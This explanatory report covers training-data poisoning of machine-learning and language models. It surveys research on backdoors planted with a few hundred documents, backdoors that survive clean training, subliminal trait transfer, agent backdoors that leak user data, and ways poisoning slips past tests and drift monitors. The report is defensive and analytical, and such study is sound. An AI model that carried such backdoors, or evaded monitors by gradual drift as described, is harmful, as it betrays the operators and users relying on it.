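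Gu and colleagues tested this by retraining their backdoored US model to recognise Swedish signs. They retrained only the final layers, a common shortcut. The new model was 74.9% accurate on clean signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the sticker. For a model retrained the same way from one without a backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%, so most of the loss came from the backdoor. The paper's abstract reports a larger drop of 25%, which the researchers got by directly amplifying the neurons that respond to the sticker. Someone who controls only the data can't do that.

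In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned the text used for initial training, then trained the models on clean data to turn them into chatbots. Three of the four attacks still had measurable effects afterwards, making the models produce gibberish, reveal private instructions, or favour chosen products or false facts. The fourth, meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, did not persist.

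Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the strongest recent evidence that a backdoor can survive clean training in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models from scratch on partly poisoned text, then put them through three stages of clean training to produce agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent issue a harmful command when a request contained a certain kind of ordinary file path. The largest model issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.0% of test requests after the first clean stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third.

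The poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5% on ordinary benchmarks after initial training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The backdoor was also hard to observe before the clean training began, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. It emerged once the first clean stage taught the model that format. A developer who tested the initial model could therefore have missed the backdoor. Backdoors did not always survive the clean training, however. The final rate was only 13.1% in the smallest model, and a backdoor triggered by a rare string of symbols reached only 10.5% in the largest.

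Two studies come closer to the operator's position because they start with a finished model that already has a backdoor. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), the backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, but 25% or 50% of the earlier training data had been poisoned, a share a careful attacker would avoid. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) tested a robot-control model trained on data that was only 1% poisoned. Clean fine-tuning lowered the backdoor's success rate from 86.4% to 73.4%. The robot's success at normal tasks also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so part of the drop in the backdoor's success rate was probably a general loss of skill.

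Clean training sometimes deactivates a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that training on clean human preferences did so for a backdoor that had made models comply with harmful requests. This result and the failed attack in Zhang and colleagues' study suggest that later training is more likely to remove a backdoor when it exercises the same behaviour that the backdoor changes, but two cases are not enough to establish a rule. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that continued clean training slowly weakened a backdoor. The speed depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data, but the study had too few cases to explain the pattern.

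Deliberate attempts to remove a backdoor are also unreliable. One method is to train a second, harmless backdoor into the model to try to overwrite the first. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), this erased the original backdoor in about 56% of 100 cases, and neither the type of trigger nor the method of fine-tuning reliably predicted when it would work. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model's normal performance. If the water utility fine-tuned its detector on its own clean recordings, it might weaken a backdoor, but it couldn't assume the backdoor was gone.

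A developer might train a new model to imitate the old one's answers on clean inputs, a method called distillation. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) found that backdoors with artificial triggers, such as a patch, almost disappeared in the new image classifier. A backdoor tied to features that occur in ordinary pictures carried over, because the clean inputs already contained its trigger and the new model learned the false rule from the old model's answers.

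### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it, as Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats far more often than it did before.

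In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the trait passed on only when the teacher and student came from the same base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise the theory in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. If both models start from the same parameters, then under suitable conditions, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves its parameters in a similar direction to the one in which the teacher's moved. The teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it picks. The easiest way for a student with the same starting parameters to match those numbers is to make a similar internal change, which also gives it the preference. A model with different parameters would match the numbers in some other way.

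Later research found that a shared base matters a great deal but is not necessary. In Tang and colleagues' tests with small models, 97% of students that shared the teacher's base came to favour the teacher's favourite animal more than any comparison student did, typically by about 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting parameters and the order of their original training data, 19% of students did, typically by less than one point. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same million number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. The student with the teacher's base named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a student from another model family did so in only a few percent.

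That paper also cites research in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose instead of numbers. This matters because purchased data is more likely to be prose. Scores can also carry a trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model was trained only on its own answers, each scored by a judge model, but it still picked up the judge's hidden preference. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model.

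More complex behaviour can also pass from a teacher model to a student. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, gave a teacher a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Their student, trained only on number sequences, answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none with male names. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next number, which carry more information than the finished sequences a data vendor would normally sell.

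Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. A replication, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), confirmed the original finding but found essentially no effect in one model, Ministral. Nief and colleagues found that the effect often vanished when the test instructions differed from the training instructions, and that it disappeared when they retrained all of the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, a popular method that trains only a small added set. But Tang and colleagues observed the effect with all parameters retrained, so it is not limited to LoRA.

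A buyer faces this risk whenever a model has produced some of the data, whether the vendor sells it openly as synthetic or a labeller has secretly used a chatbot. Reading the data won't reveal this kind of trait, and the buyer may not know which model produced it. Training a trial model on the suspect batch may not reveal the trait either. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 5,000 number sequences from a teacher model that had been told to answer in German, all written for a user named Michael, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they mixed the same sequences with 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users or for no named user, the resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

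## How little poisoned data is enough?

The amount of poisoned data needed varies widely between attacks. Researchers have planted a simple backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter language model with only 250 poisoned documents. In fine-tuning, which uses far less data than pretraining, about 100 altered examples have been enough to make an AI agent leak its user's information. Other attacks have needed hundreds of thousands of documents.

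### 250 documents at every model size

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), in which Souly, Rando and colleagues poisoned pretraining, a language model's initial training on a huge body of text. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each received about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained each combination of model size and number of poisoned documents three times. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, which made 72 models in all.

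The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the continuations' perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because an increase that large made the text noticeably worse.

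With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The backdoor was about as strong in the largest model as in the smallest, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

### Why a count differs from a percentage

Earlier studies usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. The table compares that assumption with a fixed number of poisoned documents, each 1,680 tokens long, the average length of those used by Souly and colleagues.

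| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | 250 documents as a share of the text | Documents needed to fill 0.1% of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

If an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, the work would grow with the dataset, and the largest developers would be the hardest to attack. A larger dataset offers no such protection if a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough. It may even help the attacker, because a developer that collects more text draws on more sources where someone could plant 250 documents.

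The water utility's pump-fault detector shows why it seemed natural to assume that an attacker must poison a certain percentage of the data. One mislabelled recording out of six moved its cut-off from 6 to 6.875. If the vendor had 100 recordings at each of the six readings, mislabelling a single 8 would move the cut-off only to about 6.01. A saboteur would have to mislabel all 100 of the 8s to move it to 6.875. The correct labels counteract the false ones because they apply to the same kind of pump.

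Clean text does much less to counteract a backdoor, because it doesn't contain the trigger. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, and Souly and colleagues suggest this may make up for any dilution of the poisoned data by clean data.

The researchers checked the result with a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. To save computing power, they continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model instead of starting from scratch. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the backdoor's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

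In one test, the number was much higher than 250. The researchers fed the model only poisoned examples for several steps, starting a quarter of the way, halfway or almost all the way through its original training. In each case the backdoor took hold after about four steps, or about 4,000 examples. This may be partly because poison works less efficiently when it is packed closely together. "Near-constant" therefore means that the count barely changes with the amount of clean data, though it can change with the target behaviour and how the attacker spreads the poison.

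### Harder behaviour needs more poison

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that the 250-document result does not prove that an attacker could make a leading model steal data with so few documents. It also points out that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading ones.

The experiments by Hu and colleagues, whose backdoor made an agent issue a harmful command, support the first objection. With 250 poisoned documents, models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters never issued the command after the usual clean training. With 2,500 documents and a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the largest model was given 32 attempts at each request and issued the command at least once for only 1.4% of requests. The same model reached a 92.7% success rate with a file-path trigger, but this required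 about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the training text.

These documents were about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained only about an eighth as much text as 250 of Souly and colleagues'. The 2,500-document run is a fairer comparison, and it nearly failed too. But the researchers did only one such run, and they did not try that amount with the more effective file-path trigger on their largest model. The true minimum for this kind of backdoor could be well below 500,000.

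A buyer can't judge the danger from the amount of poison alone, because its wording mattered as much in the experiments. Half of them used imitation conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the harmful command. The others used ordinary prose, such as software notes, that stated this rule as a fact. At the same 0.1% share, with the file-path trigger and the largest model, the attack succeeded for 92.7% of requests with the prose and 3.2% with the conversations.

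Hu and colleagues found that the attack grew stronger with model size. They expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, but say confirming this would take a much larger training budget. Since 4 billion parameters is tiny by current standards, the second objection also applies to pretraining.

### False medical information

Some attackers may want to spread a false belief to everyone who uses a model, which does not require a trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested this in a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study by inserting false medical articles into The Pile, a widely used dataset for training language models, and training models on the result. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US health agency's summary, concludes that even a small amount of misinformation could produce models that endanger patients.

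In the smallest attack, the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. It consisted of 2,000 articles that a language model wrote for $5. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes their finding that harmful content rose by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that over 7% of the model's answers at this level contained incorrect information, a different measure that would include mistakes an unpoisoned model also makes. With more poisoned data, the models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the false articles had not covered.

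The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard open benchmarks for medical language models, which NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, describes as unexpected. A hospital choosing a model by these scores would have had no reason to prefer a clean one.

The effect was modest compared with the backdoors, and the study does not establish that a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough. The researchers estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They multiplied the number of articles by 20 because Llama 2 had 20 times as much training text, which assumes that the attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned text.

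This assumption may be right for misinformation. A false article about vaccines competes with accurate articles, and a larger dataset contains more of the accurate ones. Graf and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, for pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. They kept the poisoned share fixed, so the largest model saw about 20 times as much poison as the smallest. Before any later training, the shift in preference was roughly the same at every size. If only the amount of poison mattered, the larger models should have shifted more, unless the effect had already reached its limit.

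Clean training afterwards removed more of the shift in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, but the model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. This is the opposite of what Hu and colleagues observed, so results from small models do not show whether the risk rises or falls in large ones. The two results may differ because clean conversations draw on a model's general opinions but rarely contain anything like the trigger for a harmful command.

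### Fine-tuning takes fewer examples

Most operators who train anything will fine-tune an existing model on a few thousand examples. Souly and colleagues tested this stage by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the percentage, even when the researchers raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They summarised the results with a formula:

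success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

To keep the success rate constant as the total number of training examples (n) grows, an attacker has to keep 0.86^β × log n constant, where β is the number of poisoned examples. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 multiplies log n by 5/3, and adding between three and four more poisoned examples cancels this out. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact numbers matter less than the weak effect of n.

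The researchers ran a similar test with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, this time with the German-switching backdoor. The backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The training settings had a larger effect than the size of the dataset. With 1,000 examples, the number needed fell from 90 to 20 when the researchers raised the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model's parameters. An attacker at a data vendor usually won't know the learning rate, but can compensate by adding more poisoned examples.

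Boisvert, Puri and colleagues extended this work to agents in *Malice in Agentland*. Developers often train agents on traces, which are step-by-step records of another agent doing a task. The researchers wanted the trained agent to send private information to an outside server whenever it encountered a trigger. They tried three routes, each open to a different attacker:

- A data vendor adds altered traces to the dataset it sells.
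- Someone who controls a website or software tool hides instructions in it. A "teacher" agent obeys them while it collects traces, and the developer then trains on a record of the bad behaviour.
- A model supplier releases a base model that already has a backdoor, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean traces.

The researchers tested each route on customer-service tasks that involve calling software tools and on web-browsing tasks. Most of the models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

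| Route | Task | Amount of poison | Rate at which the agent leaked data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered traces | Tools | 40 added to 4,000 clean samples | 0% |
| Altered traces | Tools | 80 | 1.0% |
| Altered traces | Tools | 100 | 97.1% |
| Altered traces | Websites | 225 added to 45,000 clean samples | Just above zero |
| Altered traces | Websites | 454 | 99.1% |
| Manipulated tool | Tools | 200 of 4,000 samples | 100% |
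| Manipulated web pages | Websites | 1,242 of 54,000 samples | 91.7% |
| Compromised base model | Tools | 50% of the earlier fine-tuning data | Above 90% after clean fine-tuning |
| Compromised base model | Websites | 25% of the earlier fine-tuning data | 100% after clean fine-tuning |

The rate for altered tool traces jumped from 1% to 97% between 80 and 100 samples. A developer who ran a trial on part of a poisoned dataset could therefore find no problem, then train a compromised agent on the full dataset. The agents with backdoors completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean traces, so a developer could not detect the backdoor from their normal work.

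The manipulated-environment route resembles prompt injection, in which an agent obeys malicious text that it reads. To test whether the training made a difference, the researchers showed the same text to the student agent without the poisoned fine-tuning. It leaked data in 17% of the tool tasks and 41% of the website tasks, compared with 100% and 91.7% after the fine-tuning. The poisoned traces in the website dataset had also passed two rounds of checks by other language models.

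The tests of a compromised base model used heavy poisoning, so they are weak evidence about how little poisoned data would create a lasting backdoor. In the website test, the backdoor survived even fine-tuning on a clean copy of the dataset that had been poisoned.

These experiments answer two of the objections as they apply to fine-tuning. Larger models were no safer. With 200 altered traces in the tool task, the rate was 47% for a model with 3 billion parameters and above 99% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. An attacker also doesn't need a strange trigger that a filter might notice. When altered samples made up 5% of the website data, a trigger in ordinary language worked 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a string of random-looking codes of the same length.

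A coding agent is a particularly useful target because it can run programs on its user's machine. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), written for Microsoft, describes how poisoned datasets used after pretraining and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can let an attacker run code on that machine, among other malicious activity. The datasets correspond to the first route in *Malice in Agentland* and the checkpoints to the third.

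There is less evidence about human-feedback data, which many developers buy from outside vendors. Souly and colleagues cite several successful attacks on preference data, but note that earlier studies of this stage often reported only the poisoned percentage and did not vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Without that comparison, a buyer of 100,000 preference judgements can't tell whether the dataset is safer than one with 10,000.

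### Does safety training undo the attack?

The models that produced gibberish after 250 documents never went through the training that turns a raw language model into a safe assistant. Souly and colleagues acknowledge this, and their tests of other models suggest that such training could weaken a backdoor. They took two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that switched to German after a trigger and trained them further on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and after 100 its success rate was below 30%. Similar training reduced the success rate almost to zero in the model with 6.9 billion parameters.

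However, the researchers knew the backdoor produced German, so they chose examples that trained the model to do the opposite. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't choose examples so precisely. Ordinary safety training may happen to cover the relevant behaviour, but Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived clean training that included safety examples.

The order of the data also matters. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, a long run of clean examples afterwards almost eliminated the backdoor. In their main experiments, they mixed the poison in throughout, as would happen if a developer shuffled a vendor's dataset before training. Later clean training is therefore still a serious reason to doubt the 250-document figure, but developers can't rely on it as a defence.

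### Getting the poison into the dataset

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data or controlled the data's source. An outside attacker first has to get a vendor to collect the poison, then get it past the vendor's filters. Writing the poison is cheap (the 2,000 medical articles cost $5), so most of the difficulty lies in getting it into the training data.

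At Graf and colleagues' survival rate of 0.13% for planted web comments, an attacker posting on random pages would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into a dataset. Choosing only pages with comment sections would reduce this to about 6,300, if every site accepted the post. To place 500,000 documents, as in Hu and colleagues' main experiment, the attacker would need more than 12 million such pages.

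Even the lower estimate is optimistic, because the two studies used very different texts. The planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, mostly gibberish. A site's moderators or a dataset's quality filter would be more likely to remove a long block of random characters than a short comment. An attacker could avoid the comment sections by buying lapsed web addresses that a dataset still lists, but only if the vendor distributes addresses instead of files.

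Someone who works for the vendor has a much easier task. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though there is less research on how practical this would be than on how practical it is to poison the public web. In the tool experiment, the 100 altered traces were about one in 40, and a single contractor could plausibly supply that many in the normal course of work. A reviewer who checked a random sample would have a fair chance of opening one of them, but would be much less likely to find any of 250 poisoned documents scattered through billions of words.

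## Why do acceptance tests and drift monitors miss it?

Operators usually check a model by measuring its accuracy on test records, reading a sample of the training data if they have it, and monitoring the model once it is in use. To give these checks their best chance, suppose the water utility buys a million labelled vibration recordings from the data vendor and trains its own detector instead of buying a finished one. It holds out 2,000 of the recordings for testing and will accept a detector that is about 95% accurate.

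### Overall accuracy

A test on 2,000 records only estimates the detector's accuracy, because a different 2,000 would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a detector with accuracy p tested on n records, it is:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.95 × 0.05/2,000) ≈ 0.0049

The standard error is 0.49 percentage points, so a detector that is truly 95% accurate will score between about 94% and 96% in 19 out of 20 tests.

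Suppose one pump model makes up 0.5% of the records, and altered labels cause the detector to misread it 60% of the time. The test set of 2,000 records contains about ten from this model, and the detector gets six of them wrong. Those six errors lower its accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, which is well within normal variation. The utility would need about 21,000 test records for a drop of that size to equal two standard errors.

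*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski and Severi, 2020) studies attacks that cause errors in one natural subgroup of the data. The attacker needs no trigger, because the model makes these errors on ordinary records from that subgroup. The paper also proves that, under some assumptions, no defence can stop such an attack.

In this example, the utility could find the problem by scoring each pump model separately, which would show six errors in ten records where it expected one at most. But it has to choose the right subgroup, and an attacker could pick any combination of pump model, site, age and sensor brand. Weaker attacks are also hard to distinguish from chance. If the utility split its 2,000 records into 200 groups of ten, about 17 groups would contain two or more errors even with a sound detector. A group in which an attacker caused two errors would be hard to tell apart from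 those.

Overall accuracy also gives a missed failure and a false alarm the same weight. If 5% of the test records came from failing pumps, a detector that called every pump healthy would score 95% and pass.

### Test records from the same delivery

The utility took its test records from the vendor's delivery, so their labels may be wrong in the same way as the training labels. Suppose the ten test records from the rare pump model all came from failing pumps, and someone at the vendor had marked six of them "healthy". The detector learned the same false rule from the training data, so it also calls those six healthy. The test then counts six wrong answers as correct, and the drop of 0.3 points disappears. A detector trained on accurate labels would recognise all six faults and lose 0.3 points, so the utility might choose the poisoned detector instead.

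The NSA advises developers to divide their data into non-overlapping training, development and evaluation sets. This prevents them from testing a model on records it has memorised, but a random split of poisoned data puts false labels in every set.

In *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, Cook and Klawa (2025) put systematic labelling errors into both the training and validation data and found that the resulting evaluations were misleading. Klawa works for Figure Eight Federal, a labelling company with a commercial interest in the subject, but independent evidence is consistent with their finding.

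The clearest example is RVL-CDIP, a standard benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages that models sort into 16 categories, such as letters and invoices. Larson and Leach reviewed every page and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters (*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, 2026). A model that classified every page correctly would score only about 89.5%, but the highest published score is 98.8%, which means that model disagreed with the labels on only 1.2% of the test pages. If the test set has the same error rate as the whole collection, the model must have reproduced almost nine in ten of the wrong labels.

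Some of these models may have been repeating memorised labels, since 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. Most of the pages are also stamped with identification codes from lawsuits against tobacco companies. Models learned to use these codes, which would not help them classify documents from elsewhere. A classifier that saw only features of the codes was 69% accurate, and a leading model lost 11 points when the researchers removed them.

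Nobody is known to have planted these faults, and they did not always raise scores. When Larson and Leach corrected all the defects and retrained 13 models, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 2.9 points. But a buyer who saw only the 98.8% figure would not have known that the labels were unreliable.

Scattered label errors seem to matter less than consistent ones. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong on average across ten popular datasets, but correcting or removing them did not change how the models ranked on those benchmarks. Random errors probably lower every model's score by about the same amount, whereas a consistent error raises the score of a model that has learned it.

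### Tests without the trigger

Suppose a backdoor makes the detector pass any failing pump whose recording contains a certain faint tone. If none of the test recordings contains the tone, the detector can give the same answers as one without a backdoor. Adding more ordinary recordings to the test won't help unless some happen to contain the tone.

If the tone occurred naturally in one recording in 10,000, a test of 2,000 new recordings would have an 18% chance of including it. Even then, the utility would probably see only one extra error among about 100 ordinary ones, and would have no reason to connect it with the tone.

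Taking the test records from the vendor's delivery would not help either, though they might contain the trigger more often. If the attacker had poisoned 1% of the delivery, about 20 of the 2,000 test records would contain the tone and the false label "healthy". The detector would also answer "healthy", so the test would count all 20 answers as correct. To expose the backdoor, the utility would have to add the right tone to recordings of pumps it knew were failing, which means guessing the trigger or using a specialised method to search for it.

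A test can also miss poisoning that has no trigger if the test doesn't cover the affected subject. This may be why the poisoned medical models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

### Reading a random sample

The utility has the recordings, so an engineer can listen to some of them and check their labels. Suppose an attacker has altered 250 of the million. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains none of them is:

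(1 − 250/1,000,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.78

The engineer would therefore miss all the altered recordings about 78% of the time. The engineer would have to sample about 12,000 recordings for a 95% chance of drawing at least one that was altered. Listening to them at a minute each would take 200 hours, or five working weeks.

The engineer must also recognise an altered recording when it comes up. If they recognised only one in four, they would need to check about 48,000 recordings for the same 95% chance of catching one. With clean-label poisoning, the label is correct, so they might recognise none. NSA similarly warns that subtle edits to web data are harder to defend against when they look valid to human reviewers.

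Honest mistakes make the altered recordings harder to identify. If 3.3% of the vendor's labels were wrong by accident, the 12,000 recordings would include about 400 with honest mistakes and three that had been altered. An engineer who found all of them would probably conclude that the vendor's labellers were a little careless.

Random review works much better on small datasets. In the experiment where 100 altered traces made an AI agent leak data, about one trace in 40 was altered. A reviewer who read 120 traces at random would have had about a 95% chance of seeing at least one altered trace, but would still have had to notice what was wrong with it.

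### What drift monitors compare

Once the detector is in use, the utility can install a drift monitor, which compares recent data with a reference and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. It might compare the average vibration reading, the full spread of readings, the share of pumps the detector flags as faulty, or the detector's error rate. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists feature vectors (the numbers a model receives as input), predictions, correct labels and human feedback among the signals that monitors use.

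The utility sees the vibration readings and the detector's answers immediately, but it may not know whether a pump was failing until the pump breaks down or a technician opens it. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relationship to the right answers stays the same, and monitors can often detect this without labels. In concept drift, the relationship itself changes, and fixing the model usually requires costly labelled data.

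Poisoned training data need not cause either kind of drift in the utility's own readings. The pumps vibrate as they did before, and the same vibration still indicates the same fault. Only the detector has changed, so a monitor that compares this month's readings with last month's will find no difference.

A monitor on the detector's answers might show a small difference. Suppose the utility takes 2,000 readings a month and the detector normally raises about 100 alarms. That number will vary by about ten from month to month by chance. If the detector misses six failing pumps of the rare model, the drop from 100 alarms to 94 will look like normal variation.

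*DriftGuard* (2026), which monitors software that detects toxic comments, measures comments that attack identity groups separately, because a change confined to those comments may be diluted in statistics for all the text. The utility could also monitor each pump model separately, but it would again have to choose the right subgroup.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies give an example close to the utility's in their guidance for critical infrastructure. They suggest using statistical process control, a standard factory method for spotting values outside the normal range, to monitor the downtime that a predictive-maintenance system predicts. This could catch a system that suddenly predicted a month of repairs for every generator. It would be less likely to catch a pump detector poisoned to answer "healthy", because that is already its most common answer.

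### Slow changes and fixed baselines

Poisoned data is more likely to set off a monitor when it arrives through a regular feed, because the utility can compare each batch with earlier ones. Suppose the utility subscribes to newly labelled recordings and retrains its detector every month. Its monitor raises an alarm if the average reading for pumps labelled "healthy" changes by more than 0.3 from one month to the next.

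An attacker at the vendor relabels a few mildly faulty pumps as healthy in each batch, which raises the average reading for pumps labelled healthy by 0.1 a month. No monthly change reaches 0.3, but after a year the total is 1.2. In the simple detector with a healthy average of 3 and a failing average of 9, the healthy average would rise to 4.2 and the cut-off would move from 6 to 6.6. A pump that reads 6.5 would have raised an alarm at the start of the year but now passes as healthy.

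If the monitor compared every batch with the first one instead, it would raise an alarm in the fourth month, when the total reached 0.4. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends a fixed baseline of this kind, drawn from the training data or a curated validation set. But if the training data is already poisoned, a baseline drawn from it would make later poisoned batches look normal.

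Fixed baselines also raise more alarms over legitimate changes, because ordinary drift adds up in the same way. After the utility replaces its old pumps, every new batch may differ from the first one, and someone will have to set a new baseline. If an attacker has been moving the average in the meantime, the new baseline will include those changes.

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, showed how retraining can help a patient attacker. They used recordings from a scaled-down water-treatment plant in Singapore. A neural network learned the normal pattern of sensor readings from these recordings and raised an alarm when new readings strayed too far from that pattern. The system retrained regularly on readings that had raised no alarm. The attacker controlled one water-level sensor and wanted to report a false level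 so that the plant would overflow or empty a tank.

The attacker first sent slightly false readings that stayed below the alarm threshold. The detector retrained on them and learned to treat them as normal, so the attacker could make the next readings slightly more false. In two of the seven attacks tested, the false level changed gradually, by a millimetre a second. At the default threshold, these two attacks needed only one or two poisoned samples, each a stretch of false readings.

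Halving the threshold made many of the attacks fail, and the researchers could have lowered it further without causing false alarms on this dataset. Running two detectors together, one for short stretches of data and the other for long ones, also helped. In a test on artificial signals, the attacker needed 62 poisoned samples to get past both, compared with eight and five when each detector ran alone. The researchers simulated the attacks on recorded data and assumed the attacker knew everything about the detector. They also noted that many attacks needed more poisoned data than the original training set contained, which would be difficult to deliver unnoticed.

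A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) monitor is designed to detect slow changes by adding up small deviations instead of judging each one separately. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, tested one on data for simulated robots. Each robot had a model that predicted the results of its actions, and the attacker could alter up to 10% of the 5,000 recorded steps used to fine-tune that model.

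In a pushing task, the monitor rated aggressively poisoned data as more suspicious than clean data 86.4% of the time. For stealthily poisoned data, the rate was only 50.9%, where 50% is no better than guessing. The stealthy attacker had kept each false value about as far from the true one as the clean model's ordinary prediction errors, so there was little unusual deviation for the monitor to add up.

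This stealth limited the damage. In tests where the attacker knew the model's design and parameters, the robot's score in the pushing task fell by 8%, from 1,784 to 1,641, and a simulated humanoid's walking score fell by 11%. A monitor can therefore limit the damage from an attack it doesn't detect, but even a small loss of performance in a pump detector could mean a missed failure.

### Other tests of monitors against poisoning

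In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) tested three drift detectors on five models that classified network traffic from internet-connected devices and learned from each record as it arrived. They replaced 0%, 40% or 100% of the training labels with wrong ones. The table gives the results for EDDM, the most sensitive of the three detectors, which checks whether errors are getting closer together.

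| Model | Accuracy with 0%, 40% and 100% of labels wrong | Drift alarms with 0%, 40% and 100% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 94.2%, 94.2%, 5.8% | 13, 13, 10 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 94.2%, 94.2%, 5.8% | 13, 13, 10 |
| Adaptive random forest | 94.2%, 83.9%, 5.8% | 13, 3, 10 |
| Leveraging bagging | 89.8%, 19.1%, 5.8% | 0, 15, 10 |
| Streaming random patches | 93.6%, 28.6%, 5.5% | 2, 5, 7 |

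None of these alarms coincided with a record whose label the researchers had changed. The number of alarms did not reliably indicate the damage either. It rose with the damage in the streaming random patches model, but in the adaptive random forest it fell from 13 to 3 while accuracy dropped by about ten points. An operator who saw 13 alarms could not have told whether all the labels were correct or 40% of them were wrong.

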